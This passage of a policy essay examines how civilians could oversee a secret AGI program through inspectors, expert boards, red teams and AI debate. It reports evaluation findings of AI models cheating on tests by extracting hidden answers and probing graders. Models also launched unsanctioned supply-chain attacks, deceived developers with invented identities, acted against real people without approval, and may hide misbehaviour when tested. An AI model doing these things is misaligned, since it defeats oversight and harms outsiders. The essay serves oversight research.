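AI companies have begun to promise something like resident inspectors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. As of early December, the companies had promised auditors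 but had not yet put them in place.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that outsiders can learn a lot in a few days, but only within the limits the company sets. Investigators who depend on the company's goodwill for their next visit might also soften what they write.

A permanent evaluator could have been in the building on June 27, when OpenAI's staff discovered the agents' message board and advised that the test could continue. She might have objected, or she might have made the same mistake, since the people who made it were specialists who had seen the evidence. But she could have asked why the agents needed a message board before the attack, when METR could ask only afterward.

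### What inspections cost

The most obvious drawback of inspections is delay. Engineers who are finding records and answering questions have less time to build and test, and managers in a race will say that the program cannot spare them. The nuclear board has little power to delay a program because it cannot stop work. An AGI program would lose more time if it had to wait for an inspector's signature before connecting a model, though a deadline for the inspector would limit the delay.

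Inspections also have to continue when other parts of the government shut down. After one shutdown, Lee (2026) advised the Energy Department to keep enough federal safety staff on duty during any future one, because contractors keep working at the weapons plants. AI training runs could also continue during a shutdown.

Every inspector is another person who could leak secrets or be recruited by a foreign government. As an invented example, if each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a year, 20 inspectors would add about 2 percentage points to the program's annual risk. That is a reason to limit what each inspector can access. Someone who counts tests and checks badge records doesn't need access to the model's weights. The most valuable inspections would expose more secrets, though, because an expert may have to use the model itself to judge whether the tests were adequate.

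Inspectors may also come to side with the people they inspect. Resident inspectors would spend years among them, and those who understood AI might hope for jobs with the program's contractors. Oversight bodies can also be captured through appointments. In 2026 the Energy Department took control of appointments to a citizens' board that advises it on cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that local groups used to nominate their own representatives, but White House officials will now choose the members. The Hanford board advises rather than inspects, but managers who could choose their inspectors would have the same advantage.

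Captured inspectors accuse fewer people, whether guilty or innocent. Suppose the competent inspectors described earlier grow friendly with the managers, and their hit rate falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and their false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.05. The deterrent effect drops from 15 to 7.5, so managers who would gain 10 by shirking start to shirk. Overseers would see fewer accusations, as they would if the managers had become more honest.

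Civilian overseers could find out whether inspectors are reliable by testing them. With the help of someone inside the program, overseers could secretly remove ten test records, or give ten people access to the weights without written authorization, and count how many of these faults the inspectors reported. An inspector who reported nine would be doing well, while one who reported two would be careless or compromised. Overseers can have a record removed without knowing anything about AI, but they would need an expert to write an inadequate test that looked convincing.

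## Can civilians hire experts of their own?

Overseers could borrow that expert from the program, but they would then depend on the people they were checking. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees weighing a new research program often relied on the testimony of "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved it. He wanted Congress to have its own scientific advisers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes several other lawmakers who asked for the same thing over the next nine years.

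### What a technical staff would add

The competent inspectors described earlier were right in only one accusation out of three, which would make a fair-minded president reluctant to punish anyone. Suppose he has his own technical staff check each accusation, and they confirm 80 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the mistaken ones. In 100 inspections, they would confirm about 10 of the 12 correct accusations and about 2 of the 24 mistaken ones, so about four in five confirmed accusations would be right.

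The staff would also strengthen deterrence, even though they would wrongly clear a few shirkers. The hit rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.48, but the false-alarm rate would fall much further, from 0.30 to 0.03. With a penalty of 100 and a 0.5 chance of punishment, the deterrent effect would rise from 15 to 22.5. The staff would have to read the logs and test results themselves, because they would add nothing if they relied on the inspectors' word.

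Managers would also report differently if they expected someone to understand their reports. In the example built on Crawford and Sobel's model, managers could credibly say only "low" or "high", because overseers could not check an exact number. Suppose technical staff can check the number, so managers can either prove the true risk or say nothing. Managers still want precautions set 10 points below the true risk.

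If overseers treat silence as a risk of 50, managers whose risk is between 50 and 70 will prefer to keep quiet. Once overseers realize this, they will treat silence as a risk of 60, the middle of that range. Then only managers with a risk between 60 and 80 will keep quiet, and overseers will raise their guess again. The guess climbs toward 100, until almost every manager would rather prove the real number than let overseers assume the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described this unraveling in separate papers in 1981. The unraveling fails if managers can plausibly say that they never measured the risk.

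Pimenta describes a similar change in defense ministries, where officers can keep the minister from using military information as long as only they can interpret it. They lose that control once trained civilian officials can obtain and interpret it too. Pimenta thinks that these officials need to understand both defense and how the bureaucracy works, and that people on short appointments tend to leave before they have learned enough.

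### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had expert help in overseeing a secret weapons program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, which prompted the Congressional Research Service to publish *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a history of how the committee worked.

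The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. The committee also wrote the nuclear laws. From 1951 the executive branch had to submit certain plans to it 30 days before carrying them out, which gave Congress time to block them.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy averaged about 20 staff at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It could set its staff's salaries and borrow people from the agencies it oversaw. A committee pamphlet from the 93rd Congress (1973–1974) lists two technical consultants, one of them a retired Air Force colonel.

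The joint committee's access was unusual even within Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971. But the joint committee kept its information from other members of Congress, so most of them remained uninformed.

Observers credited the committee with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, from the hostility of senior Navy officers. The committee had the knowledge to side with Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the nuclear submarine program, when an ordinary committee might have accepted the admirals' judgment.

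Rickover's case also shows how such a committee can lose its independence. Symington was disturbed by what he called Rickover's "most unbelievable influence" over the committee, and its staff seemed closely allied with the Navy's nuclear submarine faction. The committee had used one group of military experts to check another, then became attached to the first.

Nearly all the committee's members also wanted nuclear power to succeed. A 1961 study by Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal found that the committee had pushed a "willing but cautious" Atomic Energy Commission to expand its programs. By the 1970s critics accused the committee of promoting an industry whose dangers it should have examined, and Congress abolished it in August 1977. A committee that Congress created to make sure the United States reached AGI first might have the same weakness, because its experts would be more inclined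 to look for managers who were too slow than for managers who were reckless.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office and could issue subpoenas. The office could require information from any executive agency, but it could not run laboratories, and its reports set out options without recommending one. By 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million and 190 employees, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. It also hired many contractors. In just over two decades it produced about 750 studies and papers.

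*Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* credits the Office of Technology Assessment's studies with pivotal roles in several debates, including the one over defense against nuclear weapons. In 1984 the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, on the missile-defense plan that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon wanted the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused. Congress kept funding the initiative. Its members had an independent judgment they could understand, but they were free to ignore it, and some may have had reasons to want the program even if it could not stop every missile.

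The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised smaller government. Senate leaders planned to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies, according to AIP (1995), and closing the Office of Technology Assessment would supply about a tenth of that cut. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. Critics also called the office's reports slow, biased or useful only to a few members. The office closed at the end of September 1995. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a Republican congressman's tribute in the Congressional Record, praised its work as objective and thorough.

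Congress had trouble judging what it was getting for the money it spent on the Office of Technology Assessment. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, the office's reports occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. But advice that stops Congress from funding a bad idea has no visible result. Technical advice is therefore something like a credence good itself, because legislators who could not evaluate a laser weapon also could not easily judge the experts who did it for them.

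The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The office would need changes before it could help oversee an AGI program. The law lets it begin a study only at the request of a committee chair, its board or its director, and few of them might know what to ask about in a secret program. Its studies also took so long that critics thought they came too late for the decisions they were meant to inform. An AGI program might finish training a new model before a report on the last one arrived.

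Congress has since built up a similar unit inside the GAO. In 2019 the GAO planned to expand that unit from 49 analysts to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The Pentagon's own testers

The Defense Department has had an independent judge of its weapons since 1983, when Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. The armed services carry out the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major weapons and evaluates the results. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has told Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. The secretary of defense can still buy a weapon that the director has criticized.

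The office's first big test was the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. In 1985 Jack Krings, the first director, judged that the gun had not adequately protected friendly forces in simulated combat and had been out of service too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger could act on that finding without understanding radar, and he canceled the gun that year, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

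In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the office did redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The smaller staff must still carry out the same legal duties.

The number of faults the office reports will not show whether the cuts did harm, just as the nuclear safety board's letters do not show what it missed. But managers who know that fewer people are reading their test results have more reason to shirk, unless the work Hegseth cut really was redundant.

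The law's main checkpoint is also poorly suited to AGI. It comes before full production, the stage when a missile program spends most of its money and sends weapons to the troops. An AI model needs no factory, and it could do harm during training or as soon as the program's engineers began using it.

### The government's AI testers

The people best prepared to staff an oversight office may already work for governments. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000.

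The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, started smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024. Federal rules capped most career salaries at $195,200 in 2025, and leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times that.

Both institutes test unreleased models by agreement with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. A secret Pentagon program would have made no such agreement. When the Commerce Department reorganized CAISI in June 2025, it told the center to lead unclassified evaluations of AI systems that might threaten national security. To help oversee an AGI program, CAISI's engineers would need a new mandate and access to the program's secrets.

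### A board that could say no

The nuclear safety board, the technology office and the Pentagon's test director all gave advice that their superiors were free to reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts overseeing an AGI program to have binding votes. She points to the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised President Truman on atomic policy. It consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, similarly urges technologists to enter government "in positions of authority" rather than as advisers in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*.

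Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian-led board of technical experts. The president could appoint its members with the Senate's consent. They would have the same access to data centers, information and people as the contractors working on the site, and could order technical teams to report to them. The program would need the board's approval at four points:

1. Before pre-training, the long computation that gives a model most of its abilities.
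2. After pre-training, before engineers begin adjusting how the model behaves.
3. Before the program's own staff use the model, for instance to speed up research.
4. Before the model receives access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point, engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The board would decide in advance how much risk to accept. If the engineers could not make their case, the program would stop there. The board could also approve a model for some uses and refuse it for others.

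She suggests that a simple majority could settle reversible matters, such as a change in reporting rules. Steps that might be irreversible, such as deploying a new model or resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority.

Here is an invented example with five members. Suppose that when a safety case is unsound, each member has a 30 percent chance of being fooled by it. When it is sound, each has an 80 percent chance of approving it. If the members err independently, the voting rule has these effects:

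| Votes needed | Approves an unsound case | Approves a sound case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 74% |

The stricter rule lets through about a fifth as many unsound cases but delays about a quarter of the sound ones. That could be worthwhile when a mistake is irreversible, but may not be when a mistake would lose only a few weeks.

The benefit depends on the members making different mistakes. If all five had trained at the same company and shared its blind spots, they might all miss the flaws in the same 30 percent of unsound cases. The board would then approve those cases under either rule, and civilians would learn no more from a unanimous vote than from one member's opinion.

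Requiring approval would also give a president who wanted the program to move quickly a reason to fill empty seats. The weapons plants kept running when the nuclear safety board lost its quorum, but an AGI program that needed four votes would have to stop if only three members remained. The president might, however, fill the seats with people who would always vote yes.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board decide only whether a model was safe to train or use. The president and his advisers would decide what to do with it and whether to negotiate with China. She wants this limit partly because a small group with control over AGI could become dangerously powerful. She also admits that the line between safety and strategy is blurry. A board member who feared that China was about to win might accept a risk they would otherwise have rejected, and call it a technical judgment.

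### Estimating the risk separately

Before each checkpoint, a separate team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome, such as losing control of the model, and forecast the risks several steps ahead. Its members would not decide whether to go on. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that people who want to take a step may unconsciously underestimate its danger.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report on toxic chemicals and other hazards, which urged agencies to distinguish between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. The report did not recommend giving the two jobs to separate groups, because the groups might then stop talking to each other. She thinks the stakes justify separating them anyway, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

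Civilians could see when the program went ahead against its own risk estimate. If the team put the chance of an escape at 4 percent and the limit was 1 percent, a senator would know what to ask the board. But, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, nobody has a proven method of making such estimates, and a layman might mistake an educated guess of 4 percent for a measurement.

She also acknowledges that a board that applied her standard honestly would probably have to halt the program, perhaps for a long time, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. She thinks the program should be ready for that. A president who had started the program to beat China would probably object, and Congress might not pass a law that let five experts stop it. A weaker law could let the president override the board if he gave Congress his reasons in writing.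 Overseers would no longer be guaranteed a pause, but they would still get an independent judgment, and managers could not go ahead unless someone took responsibility.

### Finding qualified people

Whatever its powers, such a body would need people who understood advanced AI and how it could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking at CAISI, independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and the Pentagon's own specialists in testing new technology. These groups are small, and she expects that by then the program may have drafted many or even most of the AI companies' researchers.

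Oversight takes far fewer people than building the system, so the shortage is less serious than it sounds. The joint committee managed with about 20 staff. Congress could also exempt the new body from the federal salary cap, much as it let the joint committee set its own pay.

Many of the best candidates would still be former employees of the developers, and some would own shares in them. Congress could make members sell those shares and bar them from working for the program's contractors for several years after they leave. Those rules would deter some good candidates, and a ban on all former employees would exclude the people who knew best how the companies cut corners. Congress could instead allow no more than two of the five members to have worked for a developer. If approval took four votes, those two would need the support of two members who had never worked for one.

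Civilians would also have to decide who counts as an expert in a field where researchers disagree widely about the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against relying on machine learning publications to choose them. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas tended to see more danger, and she would choose experts who understand these risks in particular.

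Managers could object that her test would fill the board with people who were already worried. The survey cannot settle this, because it doesn't show whether studying the risks makes researchers worried or worried researchers choose to study them. A president could appoint both worried and unworried members, who would also be less likely to all make the same mistake. But under a four-vote rule, two determined pessimists could block everything.

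Overseers without technical training can at least check whether candidates make good predictions. They could ask each candidate how likely a model was to master certain tasks within six months, then see who came closest. This would reward people who understood how fast the technology was moving. Overseers would learn less about the candidates' judgment of rare disasters, since nobody could grade those predictions until a disaster happened.

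### Getting them inside

Outside experts can judge only what they are allowed to see. A Pentagon agency carries out most background investigations for the federal government, and the people running a secret program usually decide who gets access to it. Managers who wanted to keep out a skeptical expert could leave her application unprocessed. If her clearance took a year and the program lasted three, she would miss a third of it.

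Congress could take that decision away from the managers. The 1946 act gave the joint committee a legal right to information, and Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have a similar right. Officials outside the program could run the background checks and clear a pool of experts before anyone needed them. Some candidates would be real security risks, so a cleared judge or another outside official would have to hear disputes.

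A right of access may still not be enough. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and also advised President Eisenhower, withheld information from the joint committee, saying that his advice to the president was confidential. The committee's members resented this and confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how the commission should work.

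A board with a binding vote could get its members' clearances processed more quickly than advisers, who could only complain about delays. Members who could not read the test results could refuse to approve the program's next step, which would give managers in a hurry a reason to finish the paperwork.

### Watching the experts

Once hired, the experts would have interests of their own. For this reason, Pimenta counts civilian officials as a second agent, while Feaver treats them as an extension of the principal. Technical staff overseeing an AGI program might exaggerate a danger to keep their office important, or overlook one to stay on good terms with the program's managers. A senator without the expertise to judge the managers' work would also be unable to judge the staff's.

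Pimenta answers that two agents can watch each other. A manager who wants to hide a skipped test must deceive the staff or persuade them to give overseers the same story, which is harder than misleading a senator alone. But agents who work together for years may come to trust each other more than they trust the people they work for, as the joint committee's staff may have come to trust Rickover. Too much rivalry is also a problem, because each side may hide information from the other or make itself harder to watch.

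Overseers could move staff to other work every few years, but they would lose people just as they came to know the program. They could also give the president and Congress separate experts. The program's managers would then have to win over both groups, which might be harder if the president and Congress were from different parties.

Congress would need its own experts for a constitutional reason too. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress block executive actions without passing a law. A board with binding votes over the program would therefore have to belong to the executive branch, where the president could probably fire its members. If the president replaced them with loyalists, Congress would need its own technical staff to notice that the safety cases had become weaker.

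Those staff and the president's experts would sometimes disagree, and civilians would then have to decide which of them to believe.

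## What can red teams and rival experts show a layman?

When experts disagree about whether a safeguard works, overseers can ask a red team to try to break it. A red team is a group assigned to find faults in a system, plan or claim by attacking it. This suits an overseer who knows little about the subject, because the team can show that a sealed network leaks by getting one thing out. Managers who say the network doesn't leak have to argue that they have thought of every way out, which a layman cannot check.

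Overseers can also design a test whose result they can recognize. Suppose the senator who read about 40 failed escape tests stores a random word on a computer outside the model's network, without telling anyone the word. If the model later produces it, the model has found a way out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a similar target in its hardest hacking test, whose results it published on December 1, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AI models had to recover a scrambled password for the main administrator account in one part of a simulated company network. Anyone could compare the string a model returned with the correct one.

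When a red team breaks through the containment, the senator knows it has a serious flaw. She learns much less when the team fails. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of a serious flaw, and the team finds half of all such flaws. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 50 percent to 33 percent. With a team that finds nine flaws in ten, it would fall to 9 percent. She therefore has to know how good the team is, which she could estimate by planting faults for it to find, as she could with inspectors.

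Good testers word their reports cautiously when they find no problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four AI models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research. The researchers reported no confirmed instances, which is a narrower claim than saying that the models would never do it.

A break-in also does not prove that managers shirked. Suppose a shortened set of safety tests leaves a serious flaw 80 percent of the time and a full set leaves one 30 percent of the time. A red team that finds half of the flaws will break into the systems of 40 percent of the managers who shirked and 15 percent of those who ran the full set. If overseers treated every break-in as shirking, the deterrent effect with the usual stakes would be 12.5, just enough to deter a gain of 10. But they would also punish some managers for flaws nobody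 had known about. They would do better to stop the work after a break-in and send inspectors to find out how the flaw got there.

### What a red team needs

A red team needs access to the system, including parts that ordinary users never see. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, according to METR (2026). Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had more limited access when it tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It had three days for testing and could see the model's reasoning for two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it had to use an older model for part of its comparison.

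Apollo said the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, partly because it had so little time. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and finding no misbehavior may then show only how they behave when they detect a test.

Short time limits can hide a danger. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run it completed, but the median run took 42.6 hours. If the testers had stopped each run after a day, they would have recorded at least half of the runs as failures. The successful runs were inexpensive, at a median cost of $429.

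The red team should also choose its own tests. AISI wrote a new one for Astra after AI models attacked real open-source software projects. It put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be open by accident, to see whether it would attack outsiders. Managers who had fixed the list of tests before those incidents would probably have left this one out.

Finally, the red team must be able to report its findings to overseers without managers blocking them. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR states that it changed no conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation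 as robust formal oversight. In a secret program, every finding might rely on private information. The red team would therefore have to send its report to the defense secretary, the committees and the program's managers at the same time, and only officials outside the program should decide what to withhold.

Red teams can also cause accidents. In a routine hacking evaluation that covered seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without AISI's approval. Someone would therefore also need to inspect the test environment of a red team inside an AGI program.

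### What the 2026 tests found

AISI's technical staff made it one of the better-prepared testers. It measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to break into.

| Range | What the model faced | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network with no active defenders; 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts; a newer version finished 6 of 10 |
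| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial control systems | Mythos Preview could not finish; the newer version finished 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with automated defenses and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol always failed; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the April 2026 test in which Anthropic's model became the first to finish The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score.

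The newer version of Mythos Preview, which kept the same name, succeeded in six attempts out of ten, compared with three for the older one. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions were equally able, luck would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, and AISI concluded that its estimates of what the best systems can do may change with later versions of a model. A layman can at least ask whether the version that passed the safety tests is the one engineers are about to connect.

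The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a test network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on the first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the director of an AGI program had told a committee that such a network would hold until 2027, she could have been repeating the honest opinion of some of the world's best testers, but the committee would have learned more from one attempt to break in.

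Someone still has to judge what the break-in means for other networks. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and had no human defenders watching. It also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. But AISI thinks the models could probably do more than they did, especially with larger budgets or a human guiding them.

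For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's leaky test environment, gave Astra security problems in real software and hardware. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard problems unsolved. A manager could quote Irregular to reassure Congress or AISI to get money for cyberdefense.

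A layman can't weigh the reasons managers give for discounting a break-in, but she can ask the red team to fix a problem they cite and try again. If managers say the break-in succeeded because of the router, the team can repair the router and repeat the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so the engineers' time would be the main expense. An objection that managers refuse to test deserves less weight.

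### One model, three measurements

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a limit of this approach. METR estimates a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

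The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
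|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The three estimates range from about a day and a half to almost seven weeks of ordinary working time. The middle estimate's interval runs from under two days to more than five years. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

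More expertise would not obviously settle how to count cheating. If overseers want to know how much honest work the model can do, cheating should count as failure. If they want to know whether it could defeat the people containing it, breaking into the grading system is an example of the skill they are worried about. A civilian can understand that choice once someone explains it, but managers who gave her only the 11.3-hour figure would have made the choice for her.

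METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well have been right, but in an AGI program the equivalent scores would come from the managers under review.

More than one tester has found cheating, and in more than one model. AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, so overseers could not assume that a more capable successor would try to cheat less often.

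Experts may also interpret a change in misbehavior differently from laymen. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misconduct. METR said that seeing far less misconduct in a future model might be more worrying, since the model could have learned to evade detection. A senator would probably see the same drop as an improvement.

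### When experts contradict each other

OpenAI's and AISI's tests gave opposite impressions of whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reran 54,218 past internal coding tasks with each model, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra completed attacks on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

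A committee that heard only from OpenAI would think Astra misbehaved about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, while one that heard only from AISI would think it misbehaved more than four times as often. Both could be right, because OpenAI looked at ordinary coding work and AISI at difficult hacking tasks with the safeguards off. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that active safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behavior AISI saw. In an earlier round, AISI reduced this behavior from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 by more explicitly ruling out using the internet.

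Civilians can help settle this kind of dispute because they know what they want the model for. The AISI result would be more relevant to a military program that intended to use the model for difficult hacking, and OpenAI's would be more relevant to one that wanted help with payroll software.

Other disputes are about facts, and overseers can ask both sides to make a prediction before anyone runs a test. Suppose the director says that a model has at most a 1 percent chance of escaping on each attempt, and her critic says 20 percent. They agree on what a fair attempt looks like, and the red team makes 20 independent attempts. The model has about a 99 percent chance of escaping at least once if the critic is right, and at most an 18 percent chance if the director is right. A president can learn a great deal from the result just by counting escapes. He will learn less if the dispute is about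 a model that nobody has built yet, or if the two sides cannot agree on a fair test.

### Team B

The best-known American contest between rival experts was about Soviet nuclear forces. Conservative critics thought the CIA's estimates were too complacent. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders see the same secret intelligence as its own analysts and write competing estimates. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It concluded that the CIA had seriously underestimated the Soviet drive for military superiority and that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

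Later evidence contradicted some of Team B's most concrete claims. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed since 1976, the year of the exercise. Pipes kept defending the panel's reading of Soviet doctrine, which was harder to check than a count of bombers. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which drew on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

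One of Team B's arguments would have been hard to refute with any evidence. The panel had no proof that the Soviets had deployed a way of tracking American submarines without sound, but it suggested that they might have done so without American intelligence noticing. An AI expert could likewise tell a president that a model's clean record proved how well it hid its misconduct. She might be right, but the president should ask her what result would make her less worried.

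The CIA's own analysts also made mistakes. In 1989 an agency review found that official estimates between 1974 and 1986 had overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernize their long-range nuclear forces. A president who assumed the truth lay somewhere between the agency and its critics would probably have overestimated the pace too.

The choice of experts largely determined what Team B would say. The organizers deliberately selected people who were more pessimistic about the Soviet threat, as the panel's own report acknowledged, and set up no matching panel of optimists. The Senate intelligence committee later criticized the lack of balance, which laymen could see without knowing anything about bombers. Overseers should expect the same result if an AGI program's critics were chosen by its managers or by a president who wanted to go faster.

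### Does hearing both sides help?

AI researchers have tested whether someone who knows less can find the truth by listening to two better-informed sides argue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used two-answer questions about short stories. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers in front of a judge who had not read it. The models could quote the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

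The debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent and human judges' from 60 to 88 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. An expert judge with access to the story scored 92.5 percent, so the debate closed much of the gap between judges who lacked the story and one who had it.

The researchers also had judges hear from only one adviser, who argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was right. Judges did worse than with a debate. Making the lone adviser more persuasive reduced their accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive increased it. A committee that hears only from the program's director is like a judge with one adviser, and more persuasive briefings would make its judgments less accurate.

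Khan and colleagues' judges lacked information more than understanding, since any of them could have understood the story if allowed to read it, so the experiment resembles secrecy more closely than the expertise gap. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser. But some judges could see all the material and were just less capable than the debaters, which is closer to the position of the senator with a full security clearance. For these judges, debate gave mixed results compared with answering alone.

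Later work has also been mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI models debate did 4 to 10 percent better than those who heard one adviser, and even people who began with mistaken beliefs improved somewhat. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) was less encouraging. It calculated how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee much stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which makes a chess player roughly a ten-to-one favorite, oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate game and less than 14 percent of the time in each of the others.

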